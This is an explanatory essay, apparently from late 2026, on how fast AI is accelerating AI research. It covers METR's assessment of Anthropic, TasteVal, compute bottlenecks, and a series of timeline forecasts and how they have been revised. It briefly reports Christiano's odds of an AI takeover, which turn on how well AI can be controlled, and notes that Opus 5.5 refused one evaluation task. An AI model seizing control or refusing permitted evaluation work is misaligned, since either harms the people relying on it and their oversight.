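METR made such an estimate for Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR studied the company's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and interviewed about 15 employees. The work occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free computing for the analysis.

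METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that this lower figure might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

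METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration at the time of the assessment. If so, Anthropic's progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. But METR thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025, when the acceleration began. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers had seen "signs of life".

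Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". They covered estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

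METR nevertheless criticised its host, Anthropic, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. It also said that Anthropic's public report had understated the acceleration.

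In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a comment thread begun that year, the blogger nostalgebraist later suggested reasoning training as another explanation for the speed-up. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

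This explanation fits the public scores well. It also fits METR's lower estimate of 1.4, since progress in the industry's leading models had already sped up in 2024, partway through the earlier period that METR used for comparison. METR's reasons for attributing most of the speedup to AI are redacted, so readers can't weigh them against this explanation. The next year should help show which is right, because a late start on reasoning training would raise the pace once, whereas help from AI should keep raising it as the models improve.

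### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI did cause most of a doubling, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithmic progress has to more than double in speed for overall progress to become twice as fast. On the long-run trend, with yearly gains of sixfold from algorithms and fivefold from compute, algorithmic progress would have to become 2.9 times as fast. If compute were growing only 1.7-fold a year, the figure would be 2.3. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so the speed-up in labour has to be the square of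 the speed-up in algorithmic progress.

The table applies this reasoning to METR's range, assuming that AI caused all of the acceleration.

| Overall progress compared with before | Algorithmic progress | Speed-up in research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.4 to 1.6 times | 1.9 to 2.5 times |
| 2 times | 2.3 to 2.9 times | 5.3 to 8.4 times |
| 3 times | 3.6 to 4.8 times | 13 to 23 times |

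If AI caused 80% of a doubling, the labour speed-up would be about 4 to 6 times. Cotra estimates roughly 10 times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and AI has to help more and more to keep up the new pace. She notes that this is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff were informally reporting. She compares it to giving every researcher ten days for each calendar day. That would be worth more than having ten times as many staff, since large teams spend much of their time coordinating.

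METR's plausible range therefore runs from a useful assistant to something that would transform the job. The squaring step, which depends on the assumption about compute, adds a lot to this spread. If labour mattered more than compute, a much smaller speed-up would be enough.

### Testing research judgement

Most tests of AI research measure how well a model writes and runs code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is meant to measure *experimental taste*, the ability to choose informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. It has eight new problems on subjects such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. The model being tested proposes an experiment in words, then a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back. The cycle repeats until the model has used 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip or 120 hours have passed.

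Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The experts used the same coding agent under the same limits, but couldn't use AI to help design experiments. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard. A model's score is the compute the expert needed to reach a given result divided by the compute the model needed. If an expert uses 40 hours of compute to reach a result that the model reaches in 20, the model scores 2.

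The best model, Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate it would match 40 hours of an expert's experiments in about 17 hours, and running it cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts did. The leading models' scores had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

This matters for the feedback loop because better judgement makes scarce compute go further. A researcher who scores 2 gets as much from each chip as an expert would from a chip twice as fast. But the models improved much more slowly at finding better results than at reaching good results with less compute. Ignoring how much compute they used, their final results doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration.

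TasteVal also gives the models the problem and a clear score. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with quick feedback, and they didn't test the ability to choose which problems to work on, which they count as a separate part of research taste. The exact ratio deserves little weight because there were only eight tasks, and Opus 5.5 refused one, leaving results for only seven.

### Patel's argument from mathematics

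Dwarkesh Patel had long argued that AI would make slow progress in most jobs because models don't learn from experience. He changed his mind about the pace between August and November 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

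Much of Patel's argument is based on AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 they solved a Millennium Prize problem. They did this mostly by being extremely persistent and connecting ideas from different fields. Toby Ord had pointed out that there was still very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel accepted this, but replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either.

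He thinks AI research needs those abilities even less. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a proof may matter mainly for the theory it leads to. An AI company wants a method that improves its models and may not care why it works, so testing thousands of ideas one after another would be far more useful in AI research than in mathematics. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. By then many researchers had recognised the value of attention, one of the transformer's main components. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that someone could have put the pieces together two years earlier.

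Anthropic's tests give this some support. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The task has a fixed goal and an automatic score, which makes it the kind of problem Patel expects AI to solve in bulk.

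A reader, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work is turning a vague aim into a measure that a model can't cheat. In his Patel follow-up of 24 November, he answered that good measures already exist. Researchers can check how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also argued that general methods improve results on many measures at once, citing the transformer, which was invented for translation but proved useful for almost everything else. This is a good answer for pretraining but a weaker one for agents, because a model can score highly on games and maths problems and still be a poor video editor.

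### Scarce compute and slow experiments

The comparison with mathematics also leaves out the compute needed to check an answer. Checking a finished proof by computer takes little, but finding out whether a new training method works may take a large training run. If AI companies don't have enough compute for their experiments, more good ideas won't help them much.

How much limited compute would slow automated AI research depends on how far good thinking can replace experiments. Suppose labour and compute matter equally, and labour increases tenfold while compute stays the same. Research input then rises 5.5-fold if one can fully replace the other, and not at all if neither can replace the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well one replaces the other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from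 2014 to 2024. Two versions of their model gave opposite answers, so past data do little to settle the question.

There is some evidence that researchers at leading companies want to run more experiments than their chips allow. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, new security rules in August cut the computing power given to its Astra models by 59% within a week. Researchers moved work on other models onto the freed chips, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

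METR found no significant bottlenecks that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, treats this as one reason to take the assessment seriously, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several bottlenecks. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws the more limited conclusion that extra research labour must be of some use if AI did speed up Anthropic's progress without faster growth in training compute. He adds that compute could still limit the speed-up to several times today's pace. He came to see an intelligence explosion as moderately more likely, but was still unsure whether one would happen.

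Large experiments also take time, so an agent that designs a change instantly may still have to wait for a big training run to test it. Companies can avoid much of the wait by testing ideas on small models first, but the results don't always carry over. In one case, Anthropic gave a team of agents an open problem about whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, compared with 23% for two human researchers working for about a week, but their success did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

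### Judgement, and what staff believe

Even the companies that automate most still rely on people to decide what to work on. Anthropic reports that Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much worse at choosing goals. It tested this by finding 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, then asking models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. The models clearly improved, but the test used only moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so 64% doesn't mean the model has better judgement than the researchers.

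Anthropic argues that AI's weak judgement may not matter much, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If people had to do only 5% of the work, Amdahl's law would allow research to become up to 20 times as fast. Beyond that point, better AI would no longer speed up research, so the feedback loop couldn't run indefinitely.

Staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them. In March 2026 the median estimate among 130 Anthropic researchers was that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* put the gain in labour at only about 1.55 times, and estimated that a real fourfold gain would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. In May METR (2026) thought that a survey in Anthropic's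 February risk report was little evidence of the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and partly because people find such questions very hard to answer accurately. The programmers in METR's first trial had believed that AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

The later reports still matter even if those doubts are justified. If Redwood Research was right in the spring, staff were overstating their speed-up by a factor of about 2.6. If they overstated it by the same factor in the autumn, when they reported a speed-up of 12 times, the true figure would be about 4.6 times. On Cotra's assumptions about labour and compute, that is still enough for AI to have caused most of a doubling in the pace of progress.

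## Forecasts of when, and how earlier ones have fared

Forecasters turn estimates like these into dates by choosing something they can measure, estimating how fast it is growing and deciding what level would count as the milestone. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, explains its method in more detail than most. It is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027.

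### Working out a date

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead forecast the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It would be a job-level agent for one profession.

Their simplest model uses uplift, which is how many times faster the engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so the model tracks uplift minus one and assumes that it doubles at a steady rate:

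months to go = doubling time × log₂[(target uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1)]

Daniel Kokotajlo's median guesses were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. With those values, the Automated Coder would arrive in 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which is May 2028. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Change | Months from August 2026 | Date |
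|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Current uplift is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift is 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Current uplift is 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 11 months | 47 | July 2030 |
| Target is 10 | 16 | December 2027 |
| Target is 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The target matters least. Raising it from 20 to 32, as the group's full model implies, adds less than four months. That is an advantage over forecasts based on time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo had cut his requirement from a three-year horizon at 80% success to a one-year horizon, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He estimated at the time that horizons were doubling every four months, so that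 change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

Current uplift matters much more, and the evidence on it conflicts. Kokotajlo treated the 1.04 from METR's second trial with programmers as a rough lower bound. At the high end, Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in the spring.

The doubling time is the weakest input. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one grew 12-fold, doubling about every two months. The second survey was about Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then raised his estimate to 5 months, partly because two researchers he respects, Eli Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, felt growth was slower.

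Lifland and colleagues accept that staff probably exaggerate, but argue that this has little effect on the growth rate unless the exaggeration is getting worse. It could be, and the two surveys covered different groups, since the first included only 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code. If the figure of 1.25 was accurate but the true figure in the spring was 1.55, as Redwood Research estimated for research labour, the same correction gives a doubling time of about 11 months, and the Automated Coder would arrive in July 2030.

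The full model also accounts for AI speeding up its own development, so it predicts faster growth as the milestone approaches. Each author then used their judgement to adjust the results. Their final forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
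| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland chose later dates than the model produced because the model might contain unknown mistakes and good training data could run short. He made a similar adjustment in 2025 and thinks it turned out well.

Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on uplift, time horizons and AI companies' revenue all gave him nearly the same date. He chose the inputs for all three, so they aren't independent, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were. The authors say they tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, though Lifland did see the simple uplift model's results, and they admit they may have been subconsciously biased.

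### The November revision

Five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) released a much more aggressive forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the three, had given only a 50% chance that this milestone would be reached before 2029.

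The METR report was the biggest single reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Kokotajlo's August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. They then estimated a date in several ways:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
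| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point gained on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November | February 2027 |

The last method takes the group's existing model, which runs many simulations with different inputs, and discards every run that doesn't match METR's estimate of a 1.7-fold effect. Also requiring the runs to show a 1.2-fold effect in May gives a later date. The method keeps only runs that the group had considered very unlikely, which is reasonable if METR's estimate is right but selects the wrong runs if it is too high.

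METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration, AI alone would have made progress about 1.2 times as fast. That is no more than the revised simulations assume for May, so there would be little reason to change the forecast. Outsiders can't tell which figure is closer to the truth, and even people who saw the redacted evidence were unsure, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

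Even without METR's data, the methods based on staff reports and on Anthropic's automation figures still give dates between late 2027 and mid-2028. But nearly all of the new evidence, including those figures, is about Anthropic. The group published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors, though it thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the change but not its size. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but said he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 unless there was a slowdown. He thought many people were belatedly reacting to what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

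### Erdil's case for later dates

Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who previously worked at Epoch AI, expects it to take longer. In a November discussion with Kokotajlo, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

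Their main disagreement is over a *software-only singularity*, in which the feedback loop in AI research continues through many tenfold improvements even though the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed. Perhaps ten years of progress would then take six months. Erdil accepts that this could happen but doesn't think the evidence justifies a high probability.

The scenario requires AI to make ten years of algorithmic progress in six months, running its experiments on roughly the same chips. If algorithms normally become six times as efficient each year, that is roughly a 60-million-fold gain in efficiency. Anthropic's progress could double in speed, as METR estimates, and the loop could still stop long before reaching that gain.

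Kokotajlo replies that companies will probably automate the whole research process in 2027, and that progress will then accelerate greatly. He expects this to quickly remove current weaknesses, including AI's need for far more data than people require. Since people can learn from so much less, large gains in efficiency are probably possible, but we can't infer from this how quickly AI could find them.

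Erdil had made a broader case in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), when his median forecast for fully automating remote work was about 20 years away. He doubted a software-only singularity and argued that no existing trend pointed to AI automating everything within two or three years. He also expected agents to face a serious obstacle in Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with things people find effortless, such as seeing and moving, while doing well at things people find hard, such as chess.

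Agents' records since then partly support him, because they have proved famous theorems but still edit video poorly. However, his argument from trends is now weaker for programming, where the longest measured time horizon has risen from one or two hours to 27 hours. His median forecast has also moved about five years earlier, or more if "full automation" includes physical work.

Erdil does expect progress by the end of 2027, including AI that can beat any game on Steam, the largest shop for computer games, and robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed.

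His two figures are also compatible. If an intelligence explosion would lead to full automation fairly soon, they imply that the chance of full automation rises by about 10 percentage points a year until 2029, but by less than 3 points a year from then until 2040. This makes sense for someone who thinks that a feedback loop might start soon but that, without one, AI has to improve through slower growth in chips and data.

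### What each forecast is about

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave one of the shortest estimates, though he said he was speaking as a private citizen. He saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if companies didn't slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He pointed to hundreds of mathematical results from AI in about a month and to METR's findings (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

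Headlines focused on a different estimate, his roughly 10% chance of an AI takeover within a year. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that he put the chance within three years near 50% if companies failed to act. These figures depend on how well people can control AI as well as on how capable it is, so someone could accept his timeline for superintelligence and still think a takeover unlikely.

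| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | AI replaces a company's programmers | 50% by November 2027 | As fast as technically feasible |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI replaces a company's AI researchers | Likely in 2027 | No deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can do all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 | No deliberate slowdown |
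| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 33% within a year | No slowdown |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | None stated |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 50% by 2040 | None stated |

Several of these forecasts could be right together. AI might replace programmers in 2027 and researchers in 2028, while full automation, with all the robots it might require, takes until 2040. A forecast that ignores deliberate slowdowns will be too early as a prediction of actual events if companies or governments slow development.

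Even one person's dates can vary widely depending on the event being forecast. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives Erdil's median for US economic growth above 5% a year as 2055 to 2060, at least ten years after the date he gave in 2025 for automating remote work. The gap mostly reflects how long the economy would take to respond.

Large surveys of experts have the same problem. In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. When the question was instead about machines fully automating every *occupation*, the date was 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that the wording influenced the answers more than careful forecasting did. The survey also predates capable agents, so it is weak evidence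 of what researchers would answer in late 2026.

For *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR and the Forecasting Research Institute recruited a smaller panel of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on other questions. They asked the panel what would follow if AI matched top human researchers on a range of AI research tasks by 2027, including how likely progress was to accelerate more than threefold. This question is more useful because it separates people who doubt that AI will become a good researcher from people who doubt that it would matter much, which is the main disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo. But 18 people can't represent expert opinion.

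### The record so far

Carlsmith relied partly on forecasts that nobody can fully grade yet, because their dates are decades away. He cited a model by Ajeya Cotra that put the chance of AI changing the world as much as the industrial revolution did at more than 65% by 2070. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave just over a 50% chance that AI would match human intelligence by 2040.

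Many forecasts from that period already look too cautious. In 2021 Lifland's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task was 2060, similar to the view of Carlsmith's colleague Holden Karnofsky. A year later Lifland wrote that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated" progress on two major tests of mathematics and general knowledge, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In Grace's survey, the forecast date for machines doing every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023.

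Forecasts based on what AI can't yet do have a particularly poor record. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* cites a 2013 study by Frey and Osborne, which assumed that automation would depend on programmers planning for every contingency. Models that learn from data soon made that assumption obsolete. In 1999, by contrast, Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power, extended the trend in computer hardware and predicted human-level AI in 2029. That date looks much more plausible now than it did then, though it could still be wrong.

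*AI 2027* made predictions that people could check within months. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They revised this estimate to about 75% in July and to between 70% and 90% in August.

In the scenario, scores on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario also included China concentrating its AI companies' work in a national project by mid-2026, which the authors don't think has happened.

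The overall grade depends heavily on how one averages these results. In February, averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75% and their median was 84%. The authors also chose the predictions and graded them themselves. Still, few forecasters publish so much that critics can check. Events moved at roughly three-quarters of the speed the scenario predicted, which made it much more accurate than most forecasts from 2021.

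The AI 2027 authors did not expect everything to happen on schedule either. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of them, said that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 and that others had later dates. It suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile case for fast progress. News reports in early 2026 nevertheless compared the scenario's 2027 date with the group's new medians, which made the change in the group's forecasts look larger than it was.

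However, the medians moved a great deal. The table shows the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought AI had a 50% chance of matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| End of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
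| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

By November 2026, everyone who wrote the group's update gave at least a 35% chance of reaching a similar milestone before 2028. Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved almost three years later in the nine months after *AI 2027* came out, then moved back in less than a year.

Much of this reversal came from one assumption, about how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group assumed a smaller speedup. Less than a year later, METR's report led the group to conclude that it had underestimated this effect. In August the group had also graded AI's contribution to research as further behind the scenario than any other measure of progress, but in November it calculated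 that the resulting acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. A jump that large in three months probably means at least one of the estimates was badly wrong.

### Overreacting to new evidence

Cotra made a narrower forecast that is easier to check. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Seven weeks later, after METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and raised it to over 100 hours.

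Cotra's January forecast now looks more accurate than her revision. In its November update, METR found horizons of up to 27 hours, close to her original median. At the growth rate METR reported, the figure would still be below 40 hours at the end of December. This isn't an exact test, because METR had changed its tasks by then, and Cotra doubted in March that anyone would be able to measure such long horizons. But her revision relied heavily on one estimate with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

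The November forecasts could repeat this mistake, because forecasters again made large changes in response to one uncertain measurement. Ignoring such evidence would also be wrong, since forecasters who waited for certainty in 2021 and 2022 fell years behind. But a forecaster who moves a median by two years after a single report should expect to move it again after the next one, possibly in the other direction.

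Forecasters also don't always err in the same direction. Respondents to a survey about AI in 2025 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Moving all their forecasts earlier or later would have corrected one of these errors and made the other worse.

### How independent the forecasters are

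Several well-known forecasts moved to earlier dates in November 2026, but they shared much of their evidence. Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on METR's report, and Christiano cited it too. The mathematician Olle Häggström then wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that Christiano's interview had added to his own reasons for expecting dramatic changes sooner. If METR's central estimate is wrong, all of these forecasts are weaker.

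Forecasters also influence one another directly. Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time for uplift partly reflects Lifland's and Greenblatt's opinions, and his median in August 2025 moved after a conversation with Greenblatt. Deferring to well-informed colleagues is often sensible, but it makes their agreement weaker evidence. Lifland has said that he shortened his timelines in mid-2024 at least partly because he was spending time with people who had shorter ones. In 2021 he had allowed for the possibility that people who expect AI soon are more likely to work on it.

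A reader's comment on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised a similar concern. The survey the group had chosen to track public attention to AI had hardly moved, but the group felt that AI had become much more prominent. The reader replied that people who study AI mostly meet others who care about it, so they should trust the survey more than their own impressions. Kokotajlo agreed that they should if they had nothing else to go on. The same problem could affect judgements of how useful coding agents are, since many of the people forecasters talk to work at AI companies and use the best models all day.

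Forecasters who share the same evidence can still disagree. In August, Lifland and Kokotajlo had the same model and had worked together for years, but their median forecasts for an Automated Coder were still 26 months apart. When a reader pointed out that their forecasts weren't converging, Lifland called this "somewhat concerning". Much of the remaining difference comes from how far each of them trusts the model, and another benchmark result is unlikely to settle that.
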